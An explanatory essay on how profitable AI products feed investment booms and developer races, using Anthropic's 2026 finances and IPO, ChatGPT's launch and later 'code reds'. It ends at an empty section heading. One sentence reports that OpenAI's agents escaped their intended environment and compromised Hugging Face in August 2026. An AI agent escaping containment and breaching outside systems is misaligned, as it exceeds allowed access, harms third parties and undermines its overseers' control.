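# How profitable AI products can set off investment booms and races among developers

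## The claim that profitable AI products can start a race

Some people who study the risks of advanced AI argue that a very profitable AI product attracts investors and competitors, which speeds up the development of more capable AI and leaves less time to make it safe. They suggest that a developer might slow the whole field down by keeping a lucrative product off the market, or by selling it less widely than it could.

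The argument is about frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Commercial deployment means offering an AI system to paying customers or the public, rather than using it only inside the company that built it. Commercial restraint means delaying, narrowing or forgoing a profitable use of a model the developer already has. Even if profitable products do feed a race, advising one company to hold back may be useless, because its restraint changes very little if a rival would release much the same product a month later.

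### How a frontier developer earns and spends money

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a convenient example because it published its accounts in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares on the stock market. It sells the same models in several ways. Individuals can subscribe monthly, and the investment site Inter Capital lists prices of $20 for the basic plan and $100 to $200 for heavier use. Software companies can connect their own programs to the models through an application programming interface (API) and pay by the token, a small chunk of text that models read or write. Large customers can also reserve capacity at a fixed rate. Businesses provide roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that 11,900 businesses now each pay the company more than $100,000 a year, up from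 950 in September 2025.

The largest cost is computing power, or compute. Developers use training compute to build a model and run the experiments behind it, and inference compute to run the finished model for users. They pay for training before they can sell the model, and that cost stays the same however many customers the model attracts. Inference costs grow with every request. A product that customers like can therefore cover its own running costs and leave money for the next model. In the second quarter of 2026, by Tully's figures, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion against $5.6 billion in compute costs. Two quarters earlier, it had earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute.

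Each new model usually needs more compute than the last. Developers have improved their models largely by making them bigger and training them on more data, but the returns diminish, so another improvement of the same size tends to require multiplying the compute rather than adding a fixed amount. Better algorithms make any given level of capability cheaper each year, but developers have generally put the savings into stronger models. They also pay for the many smaller experiments that come before the final training run, including the ones that fail.

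Training and inference are less distinct than they were a few years ago. Tillman (2026), writing for the research group Forethought, describes "test-time scaling", in which a model does better on a task by using more compute while working on it, usually to reason at length before it answers. Tillman thinks this has probably sped up AI progress in general. One form of it helps only up to the amount of compute per task that the model used in training, so for that form, training and inference compute have to rise together. Many of the same chips can also do both jobs, so a data centre that a developer rented to serve customers can often train models too. This is one reason why commercial success and research progress are hard to separate.

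### The chain of five links

For a product to cost the world time, its success has to travel a long way:

1. A product succeeds, so that customers pay for it in large numbers or at high prices.
2. Investors and rival developers revise what they believe about how much money AI can make, and how soon.
3. Money flows in, from outside investors and from the other businesses of large technology companies.
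4. The money buys compute and staff, and it lets new companies enter the field.
5. Capabilities advance faster, and caution gets less time.

The middle of this chain is an investment boom, a rapid rise in spending on a technology, driven more by expected profits than by current ones. The end is a race, in which each developer moves faster or spends more because it expects its rivals to do so. Either can occur without the other. Investors could spend heavily on a single monopolist, and two laboratories with rich owners could race without outside capital. The chain can also reinforce itself, because developers can use a more capable model to build the next successful product.

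Customers can stop this process at the start by cutting their spending on AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies that balk at their AI bills, and quotes Matt Rogers, an executive at the startup Mill, who calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Some of those models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. The article also cites a consultant who said a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. That figure is somewhat doubtful, since it would be about an eighth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue that spring. The complaints did not stop Anthropic's sales from growing, though growth slowed in the third quarter. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, gives quarterly revenue of $4.7 billion, then $11.6 billion,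 then about $17 billion.

A product's success changes beliefs only if it surprises people. The standard example of a surprising success is ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. If everybody already expects AI to be lucrative, investors may learn nothing from a successful product. A success may also discourage rivals if they conclude that the winner has taken the market or has an advantage they cannot copy.

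Persuaded investors still need money to invest, and they may move it from one AI company to another without increasing the field's total funding. They can also change their minds. Williams points out that Anthropic has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute, and that its annual revenue must also grow to hundreds of billions to recoup it. If a leading developer visibly missed a target like that, disappointing sales would lower expectations and then spending through the same mechanism.

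Anthropic's accounts suggest that the money can buy a great deal of compute. The company's own capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips) was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, because it mostly rents. But Tully counts seven contracts for computing capacity worth $630 billion in total, and Anthropic must pay 70% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. But factories, power connections and experienced researchers take years to add, and until they arrive, extra money partly bids up prices. Some of the new capacity will also go to serving customers rather than research. New entrants can also spread resources thin, since ten companies with a tenth of the chips each might train weaker models than one company with all of them.

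The last link combines two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that more compute and more people produce stronger models sooner, which fails if returns diminish steeply enough. The second is that caution loses out, which at least has a formal argument behind it. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a 2026 economic model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, of firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, firms believe that being first is enormously valuable, and catastrophe is possible. Under those conditions, a high degree of competition can make the race riskier. This result depends heavily on a trade-off in which resources devoted to moving faster cannot go to safety. A boom eases that trade-off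 to some extent, because a company that can raise $65 billion in one round, as Anthropic did in May 2026, can pay for more safety researchers as well as more chips. But money cannot easily buy more calendar time, and the worry about races is mostly that there will be too little of it.

Each link depends on the one before, so weaknesses multiply. In a hypothetical example, if every link passed on four-fifths of the effect it received, about a third would be left at the end. The advice depends on the counterfactual effect of a release, which is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. That effect could be much smaller than the boom that follows.

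### Where the advice comes from

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the advice in a series of essays in 2022 and 2023. The first essays were about a more dramatic situation than a product launch. Karnofsky (2022) defined the "deployment problem" as the question of how and when to build and deploy powerful AI when nobody is sure how safe it is or how close others are to deploying their own. The essay describes a hypothetical company, Magma, that believes it is close to "transformative" AI, meaning, roughly, AI that could automate the work behind scientific and technological progress. Karnofsky argued that Magma should concentrate on making its systems safe, guard them against theft, seek deals with other companies that would reduce the pressure to race, and be careful with information that would speed up less cautious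 developers. Karnofsky doubted that ordinary market incentives would lead companies to do all this, because a system can be safe enough to sell and still be dangerous once it becomes more powerful.

A shorter version for general readers followed on 22 December 2022. Karnofsky's *Racing through a minefield* (2022) compares developers to runners who want to be ahead of the others, in a field where one mine can kill them all. A developer that pushes forward too fast may cause a catastrophe, and one that goes too slowly may leave the lead to somebody less careful. The essay pictures two companies that would both prefer to take their time, and that hurry only because each fears the other. (By 2025 Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic, thought that many developers genuinely wanted to race, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.)

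Some people want more time because alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as their designers intend, is unfinished, as is the work of detecting when they don't. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in 2026 that no laboratory had solved these problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In August of that year OpenAI's own agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the company paused part of its frontier development. Extra months would let researchers test more ideas, let governments and companies agree on standards and tighten their security against theft, and give the public time to understand what is at stake. These reasons don't appeal much to people who think the danger is small or who expect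 large benefits from getting advanced AI early, so disagreement about how dangerous AI is leads to disagreement about restraint.

Karnofsky gave the advice about hype and products in early 2023, in *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century*. After recommending safety research, strong security and shared standards, the essay asks companies to avoid "unnecessary hype and acceleration". Karnofsky's default view is that "the fewer flashy demos and breakthrough papers a lab is putting out, the better". One reason, similar to the chain above, is that too much money arriving too fast could bring in many companies that rush to build transformative AI with little regard for the risks. Karnofsky calls this a best guess and says the matter is not clear-cut. The essay also discloses that Karnofsky's wife worked at Anthropic, had earlier worked at OpenAI, and held equity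 in both.

The essay accepts that a careful developer has to raise money, recruit and stay near the front of the field, and it doesn't tell companies to stop selling. It describes their position as walking a tightrope between success and caution. It recommends that companies set up a way to decide, perhaps with an advisory board or an internal task force, whether a particular release would add to hype and acceleration, and that they consider the effects on the world as well as on their profits. It also recommends choosing investors and employees who could accept a decision not to deploy something very profitable, and warning them early that the company may make one.

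### Releasing, publishing and training

Discussions of restraint often conflate three decisions that Karnofsky's essay treats separately: whether to publish a new research result, whether to launch a product that could feed the hype, and when to stop training more powerful models. His line about demos and papers covers the first two, and the essay discusses the third under another heading.

Releasing a product brings in revenue and shows everyone that there is demand. It does not by itself reveal how the developer built the model, although rivals can learn something by studying the model's outputs. A public demonstration without a product earns nothing directly, but it can still contribute to a race by changing what investors and rivals believe.

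Publishing research and selling products can both speed up competitors, but they do so in different ways, and a company can do either without the other. A rival that reads how to train a model more efficiently can make progress without raising more money. Releasing a model's weights for download comes close to doing both, since other developers get a working model they can build on. Karnofsky was also unenthusiastic about releasing weights, partly because it could add to hype and acceleration and partly because it would make safety standards harder to enforce.

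Training a stronger model advances the frontier even if the model stays secret. Commercial restraint as defined here doesn't prevent this, because it concerns only what a developer does with a model it already has. This gap matters in practice because a model can help build its successor inside the company before any customer has used it. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Some of that language is routine, since a prospectus has to list what could go wrong.

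## How a successful product changes what investors and rivals believe

A research paper can show that an AI system works, and a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) can show how well. Neither is good evidence that people will pay for the system, and investors have reason to be sceptical because plenty of impressive technology never finds customers. When millions of people start using a product, investors have less need to guess about demand. Rivals learn this at the same time, at almost no expense to themselves.

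### A worked example

Suppose an investor believes there is a one in ten chance (odds of 1:9) that a new kind of AI product has a market worth $100 billion, and that otherwise the market is worth nothing. Building the product would cost $15 billion. The expected value of the market is 10% of $100 billion, or $10 billion, so the investor turns the project down.

Then another company launches a product of this kind and it goes viral. The investor thinks this was four times as likely if the market exists as if it doesn't. (The ratio isn't higher because people also flock to novelties they would never pay for.) Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, multiplies the old odds by that ratio, which raises them to 4:9, or about 31%. The same project now has an expected value of $31 billion, twice what it costs, although nobody has improved the technology.

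How much this matters depends on where the investor started:

| Belief before the launch | Belief after it | Expected value before | Expected value after | Fund the $15 billion project? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | $1 billion | $4 billion | No, and still no |
| 10% | 31% | $10 billion | $31 billion | No, then yes |
| 30% | 63% | $30 billion | $63 billion | Yes, and still yes |

The project is worth funding once the probability passes 15%, so the launch changes the decision only for people whose estimate starts below 15% but close enough for the evidence to raise it past that point. If most of the money belongs to people who are already convinced or who think the idea is absurd, a viral product may not shift much of it.

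Investors also learn from a product that flops. Suppose a product has a 40% chance of going viral if the market exists and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If the product doesn't go viral, the investor who started with a 10% estimate that the market exists lowers it to about 7%. Before the launch, there is a 13% chance that this investor's estimate will rise a lot and an 87% chance that it will fall slightly. On these invented numbers, most releases would make investors slightly less confident, and the occasional surprise hit would account for nearly all of the new investment.

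The example also assumes that the investor gets the whole market. If others see the same news and the investor expects to get half the market, the project is worth $15.4 billion after the launch, barely more than it costs.

### ChatGPT, November 2022 to March 2023

OpenAI started building a chatbot in early 2022 and nearly dropped it. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that test users weren't sure what to talk to it about, and that OpenAI turned for a while to specialist chatbots for professionals but lacked the data to train them. "None of us were that enamored by it," Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes (quoted in Willison, 2025). Forbes also gave the success of image generators such as Stable Diffusion as one reason OpenAI changed its mind, so one successful product may have helped bring about another.

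On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview", and a million people used it within five days. Some employees had bet on how many users it would have in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account in The Atlantic that Willison (2023) quotes.

The best-known figure from that winter, 100 million monthly users, came from analysts at the Swiss bank UBS, not from OpenAI. They estimated it from web-traffic data collected by the firm Similarweb and published it on 1 February 2023. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) adds that about 13 million people a day visited in January, more than double the December level. Wodecki (2023), in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*, gives a more exact figure of 123 million unique visitors a month, up 116%, which implies about 57 million in December. The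 daily and monthly figures suggest that the average visitor came on only about three days in the month. Visitors were also using it for free, since OpenAI introduced its $20 subscription at about the time UBS published its note. The figures were therefore stronger evidence that people were curious about ChatGPT than that it could support a business.

Google did not wait for the UBS estimate. On 21 December, three weeks after the launch, Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that Google's management had declared a "code red". Their story drew on a memo and an audio recording. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had redirected numerous groups inside the company, and until a conference planned for May, teams from research, from Trust and Safety and from other departments were to help develop and release new AI prototypes. Trust and Safety is the department that deals with harmful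 content and misuse. Its staff may have spent some of that time vetting the prototypes, but this does look like an early case of caution losing people to speed. Google also set up a fast-track review so that AI projects could get out sooner, according to The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023). (Pichai said in that interview that somebody else had declared the code red.)

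Google learned from ChatGPT's success that the public wanted a chatbot and would tolerate its mistakes, at least from a startup. It learned little about the technology, because its own researchers had developed much of it and it had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, that it had not released. The public's interest was unwelcome news because advertising brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue, and people who get a direct answer have less reason to click on an advertisement. Pichai said in 2025 that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" if ChatGPT had not come out first (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*).

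On 23 January 2023 Microsoft (2023) announced a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" in OpenAI. It gave no amount, but Kahn puts it at up to $10 billion. Much of this was a bet on the future. In documents that Kahn saw, OpenAI expected 2022 revenue of just under $30 million and a loss of about $545 million, and forecast revenue of $200 million for 2023 and $1 billion for 2024. Venture capital firms competed to buy shares from OpenAI's employees at a reported valuation of $29 billion, nearly a thousand times its 2022 revenue.

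ChatGPT only partly explains this. Microsoft had already invested in OpenAI in 2019 and 2021, and OpenAI was already raising money when it released the chatbot. The launch may have done more to raise OpenAI's valuation and attract other investors than to persuade Microsoft to keep investing.

The large technology companies held their quarterly calls with investors in early February 2023. *Big tech is making big AI promises in earnings calls* (Bove, 2023) reports that Apple's chief executive called AI a "major focus" and Meta's finance chief said the company was investing heavily in it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised that people would "very soon" be able to use the company's newest language model alongside its search engine. On Monday 6 February Google announced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT. The next day Microsoft presented a version of its search engine Bing that used OpenAI's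 technology. Marketing Beat's *Alphabet shares fall after Google AI Bard ad fluffs chatbot answer* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that "the race starts today".

Journalists noticed that Google's chatbot, Bard, gave a wrong answer in its own advertisement. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value that day, with its shares down by as much as 9%, according to The EastAfrican's *Alphabet shares dive after Google’s chatbot gives incorrect answer* (2023). An analyst quoted in PhoneArena's *Google's Bard AI chatbot makes incredible $100 billion blunder* blamed the mistake on weeks of scrambling to catch up. Investors were also worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft, which gave the company a reason to move faster rather than spend more time checking its work. Google opened Bard to the public in late March, and its chief executive,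 Sundar Pichai, compared it to a "souped-up Civic" in a race against more powerful cars.

Smaller investors also shifted money toward AI. By September 2023, a quarter of American venture capital was going to AI companies, more than double their share a year earlier, according to figures from Crunchbase, a firm that tracks startup funding, cited in Tech Brew's *AI is gobbling up a bigger slice* (2023). Total venture funding was shrinking, though, so the amount going to AI rose by less than the share did, and some of it would otherwise have gone to other kinds of startup.

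### Why a small technical step had this effect

Very little in ChatGPT was new. OpenAI (2022) described it as a tuned version of a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year. The company used the same methods as for an earlier model, InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw ability between the models. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, pointed out that developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 therefore gave people who followed AI through papers and test scores little reason to change their views.

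ChatGPT made the model easier to use. Before, people had mostly needed to connect a program to it and word their requests carefully to get what they meant. ChatGPT was better at inferring what people wanted, and they could reply and try again if it got something wrong. Anyone with a web browser could use it for free.

The public had probably also underestimated existing models, so technology that was most of a year old seemed new. Sandhini Agarwal, who works on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that people who use the models every day forget how surprising they can be to everyone else. These explanations are plausible, but people came up with them afterwards, and they would explain the success of a product with a tenth of the users about equally well. Leike said that the team did not understand what was driving the popularity.

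ChatGPT's launch shows how hard it can be to follow the advice to consider, before each release, whether it would add to the hype. OpenAI's employees knew the product better than anyone, yet their most optimistic guess about its popularity was too low by a factor of ten or more. Before the launch, the team had checked that ChatGPT was somewhat safer and more factual than the models already available, and that seemed good enough to them. An advisory board that judged releases by technical novelty would probably have approved ChatGPT without much discussion.

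### Coding agents and the evidence of revenue

Coding agents are programs that use a model to write, run and correct software over many steps, with little supervision. The best-known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They became a large business during 2025 and 2026, without anything like the rush of curious users that ChatGPT drew in its first two months. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) calls them an "enormous moneymaker" and a strong contributor to Anthropic's fast-growing revenue. The number of users matters less than how much each one uses the product. A software engineer running several agents can use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year.

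Sustained payment is better evidence of a market than a burst of free use. A company might try a coding agent because it is new, but it is less likely to keep paying large bills every month for that reason. If the investor in the example thought such sales were twenty times as likely if the $100 billion market exists as if it doesn't, the odds would go from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of about 69%. Sales also give some idea of the market's size, which visitor counts hardly do. But outsiders are slow to learn a private company's revenue, and they often learn it in pieces. Revenue also isn't profit, and customers who are still experimenting may cut back later.

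Rivals also saw strong evidence of demand for Claude among their own staff. Second Thoughts cites reports that several engineers at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, threatened to leave if they had to give up Claude for Google's own tools. OpenAI responded with a quick series of improvements to Codex, and by the second quarter of 2026 it had narrowed the gap with Claude Code.

The effect on other companies' investment is less clear. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) uses the release of Claude Code 2.0 in autumn 2025 as a dividing line. It measures companies' exposure to AI by how closely their share prices had followed developments in AI up to 26 September, and compares this with their later capital expenditure over three quarters. Among companies that had spent the same amount the year before, those one standard deviation more exposed spent about 9.6% more. This fits the idea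 that coding agents convinced managers to invest. But the most exposed companies may have been planning to spend more anyway, and exposure to AI in general isn't the same as a reaction to one product.

Some investors also changed their view of which companies would lose out. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) tracks the shares of 31 companies around announcements about AI agents between January and March 2026. The clearest reaction came around 24 February, and even then investors mainly marked down companies with certain business models.

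### OpenAI's own code red

By late 2025 chatbots had a proven market, but investors and rivals could still change their minds about who would win it, sometimes very quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's chance of having the best model fell from 75% to 14% on prediction markets within an hour, according to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* (2025).

Google released Gemini 3 in mid-November to strong reviews and added it to its search engine the same day. On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared the company's own code red in a memo to employees. *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) gives the figures behind the alarm. Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million. ChatGPT still had more than 800 million weekly users, but visits to its website had fallen in November.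 The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated OpenAI's share among business customers at 27%, compared with 40% for Anthropic and 21% for Google. OpenAI disputes that estimate, and Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.

Google attributed part of Gemini 3's improvement to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Many people in the industry had thought the gains from this stage were mostly used up. There were rumours that several of OpenAI's large pre-training runs that year had produced nothing better than its older models. If so, Gemini 3 showed OpenAI that a method it was struggling with could still work.

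OpenAI postponed its plans for advertising and a larger shopping service and, to a lesser extent, its work on agents, so that it could concentrate on ChatGPT and its underlying models for eight weeks. It had been counting on the postponed work to bring in revenue and help it break even by 2030. OpenAI did this to compete harder, although putting off profitable products can look like commercial restraint. A developer that gives up revenue this way may improve its models faster for a time.

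The code red itself may have achieved less than it appears to have. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in mid-December and regained the top position on many benchmarks, but Fidji Simo, who runs the company's applications business, said that the model had been in the works for months and that the extra resources had only helped. OpenAI had also declared code reds before, over the Chinese developer DeepSeek and over Claude. They seem to have become an ordinary way for the company to set priorities, so each new one is weaker evidence that something extraordinary has happened.

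### Releases that set off no surge

OpenAI's GPT-3 is probably the best example of a release that mattered technically but changed few minds about how much money AI could make. OpenAI gave developers access to it in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and followed it with InstructGPT in January 2022 and GPT-3.5 some months before ChatGPT. Heaven notes that OpenAI pitched none of these models to the public. The company's revenue in 2022 was under $30 million, which suggests the business was still small after two years of selling access. Microsoft did put more money into OpenAI in 2021, but it was only one investor and already knew the company well. Kahn reports that a $2 billion Microsoft investment, apparently this one, stayed undisclosed until January 2023.

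The developers who tried GPT-3 saw what it could do, but they were a small group, and few outsiders knew how many there were. ChatGPT's popularity was public, so Google's executives knew that Microsoft had seen the same usage numbers, and investors in both companies knew this too. ChatGPT also threatened Google's search advertising business, and Google had the money to respond. GPT-3 might eventually have posed a similar threat through products that other companies built on it, but it had not done so by late 2022.

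Share prices allow a rough comparison across many releases. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) found that companies more exposed to generative AI had better returns after ChatGPT came out (covered in *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance*, 2024). *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that shares more sensitive to AI beat less sensitive ones, on average, in the days around 29 later releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, though a few large surprises could account for most of the difference. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds hints that releases of open-weight models are associated with lower returns for American technology companies focused on AI, but the estimates are too imprecise to rely on.

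DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model released on 20 January 2025, is the best-known case of a successful release that made investors more pessimistic. They barely reacted that day. Prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after adoption data and outside analyses had circulated, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The delay suggests that investors were waiting for evidence of use, although other news that week makes this less certain. Part of the reaction came from DeepSeek's claim to have trained its models cheaply, for under $6 million according to Quartz. If the claim was right, American companies might have been overpaying for compute. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia plunged, and OpenAI declared a code red in response to DeepSeek.

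## How sales and outside capital pay for more capable models

A developer's gross profit is its revenue minus what it pays for inference compute, and its gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to supply to one more user. But a customer who uses an AI model ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. A developer can therefore have millions of customers and still have little money left for research.

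The research group Epoch AI, working from press reports of Anthropic's projections, estimates that the company took in $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent $2.7 billion on compute to serve its customers, leaving a gross margin of 40%, or $1.8 billion. That was less than half of the $4.1 billion Anthropic spent on compute for research and training. Its total expenses came to about $9.7 billion, so investors paid for more than half of them.

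### What happens when revenue doubles

Suppose a developer's annual revenue doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion while its gross margin stays at 50%. Suppose also that investors value the company at 20 times its annual revenue, and that it sells new shares amounting to 5% of the company.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Gross profit, at a 50% margin | $5 billion | $10 billion |
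| Value of the company, at 20 times revenue | $200 billion | $400 billion |
| Money from selling 5% of the shares | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Total | $15 billion | $30 billion |

If a company has a gross margin of 50%, is valued at 20 times its annual revenue, and sells a 5% stake, each extra dollar of annual revenue brings in 50 cents of gross profit from customers and a dollar from shareholders (5% of $20). In general, shareholders provide more than customers whenever the fraction of the company sold, multiplied by the ratio of its value to its revenue, is larger than the gross margin.

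This means a product can pay for research even if it makes very little profit. With a margin of zero, the developer in the example would still raise $20 billion from its shareholders after doubling its revenue, provided they believed that profits would come later. But its budget would also depend on how much growth investors expected. If they took the doubling as a sign of further growth and valued the company at 30 times revenue, the share sale would bring in $30 billion. If they thought growth was nearly over and valued it at only 8 times revenue, the sale would bring in $8 billion, less than before the doubling.

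The comparison somewhat overstates how much shareholders contribute, because customers pay every year and a share sale raises money only once. The developer can sell another 5% next year, but that reduces its existing owners' stake. The developer must also cover salaries and other costs from its gross profit before it can buy training compute.

### Anthropic's share offering and its bills

Anthropic's public share offering in November 2026 came close to these numbers. The company sold about 956 million shares at $83 each, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026). This raised roughly $79 billion before fees. Existing shareholders sold about 24 million more shares and kept the proceeds. The new shares made up about 5% of the company, and the $1.5 trillion valuation was about 22 times its annual revenue, estimated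 as four times third-quarter revenue.

The offering raised more than twice Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year, which was $33.2 billion according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The shares closed their first day at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic received nothing from the first-day rise in price, because by then investors were trading with one another. But a higher price helps a company the next time it sells shares and makes its shares more attractive as pay for researchers.

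Compute costs can quickly absorb extra sales, as they did at Anthropic in the third quarter. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the quarter before, but operating expenses rose by $6.9 billion, to $17.5 billion. An operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that compute costs rose to 58% of revenue. Anthropic mainly blames compute rented on short-term contracts, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals.

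Anthropic would have made an operating profit without $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. The net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, which had become more valuable. But Anthropic also estimates that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts cost it about $600 million in revenue between the two quarters. If rivals force prices down, customers contribute less money to developing the next model, even while they use the current one more.

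Anthropic has so far spent little of its investors' money. Mowshowitz calculates from the October filing that it had raised $141 billion over its lifetime and still held $131 billion, and that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. So investors have supplied far more money than customers' margins have, as in the example, but customers have paid for most of what Anthropic has bought. The investors' money has mattered mainly because it lets the company make very large promises to suppliers.

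Those promises come to about $895 billion, most of it for compute and infrastructure. AP reports that $70 billion falls due within 12 months, about a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* that about $448 billion falls due before the end of 2030. After the first year, the payments therefore average roughly $115 billion a year through 2030. If compute kept taking 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $200 billion in annual revenue to cover them, three times what it brings in now.

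Customers have promised Anthropic much less than Anthropic has promised its suppliers. Most of its revenue comes from customers who pay for the tokens they use, as MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) explains, and Anthropic warns in its filing that "much of it is not subject to long-term contractual commitments". A developer that takes a profitable product off the market still owes its suppliers for the capacity, so each long-term contract with a supplier makes it more expensive to hold back later.

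### Borrowing against future revenue

Anthropic itself owed only $6.2 billion at the time of the offering. Other companies have borrowed much more on its behalf, and they own the equipment it uses. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of such debt, for a construction programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025. The largest piece pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, AI chips that Google designs, and works like this:

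1. Anthropic agrees to lease the chips for five years.
2. A company that exists only for this deal, AI XPV Platform, borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors and buys the chips.
3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the lenders.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip supplier Broadcom can take over the lease or have the equipment sold. It then covers the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

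Broadcom backs the $30 billion with its own credit but doesn't provide the money. It supports Anthropic, a younger company, because it makes money when Anthropic installs more chips. Investors lent the remaining $4.5 billion without this protection but asked for 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part. Some of that gap would exist anyway, since the protected lenders are also repaid first.

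The data centres that will house the chips have a similar arrangement. Developers at five sites have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build them, and a company called Fluidstack will rent the finished buildings for Anthropic's use. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

These loans don't fit a simple version of the chain, in which sales come first and the money follows. When Anthropic announced the programme, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders put together much of the financing in early 2026, before revenue jumped. They were lending against future sales, with guarantees from two large suppliers in case those sales never came. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. That growth presumably helped to convince the lenders,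 but no particular product had to succeed in 2026 for them to provide the money.

Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to limit the growth of frontier compute in the near term. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2028 for Anthropic, OpenAI and others. This may get harder. Ortutay notes that borrowing has become more expensive, partly because of inflation fears.

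### When a supplier is also an investor

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. Amazon and Anthropic made such a deal in April 2026. Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion, with an option to invest up to $20 billion more, and Anthropic agreed to spend over $100 billion in the next decade on up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's computing capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Amazon gets a larger stake in Anthropic, and the money it invests returns as sales when Anthropic pays to use Amazon's data centres.

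Even if Amazon invests the full $25 billion, Anthropic has to find another $75 billion or more from customers and other investors. The deal still carries risks that an ordinary purchase doesn't. People who see Amazon's cloud sales growing may overestimate independent demand for AI and invest more as a result. If Anthropic's customers left, Amazon could lose a large cloud customer while its stake in Anthropic also lost value, which is one way a boom can turn into a bust.

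Amazon's position is not unusual. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of one class of its non-voting shares as "primarily strategic business partners". Parekh (2026), writing in *AI* about the company's draft filing, puts its commitments at $111 billion to Google's cloud business, $110 billion to Amazon's and $31 billion to Microsoft.

Part of what customers pay for Claude goes to Google, which competes with Anthropic at the frontier and can spend the money on Gemini. Revenue from a successful product can therefore fund other developers' models quite directly, without anyone changing their mind about AI.

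### Spending by the largest technology companies

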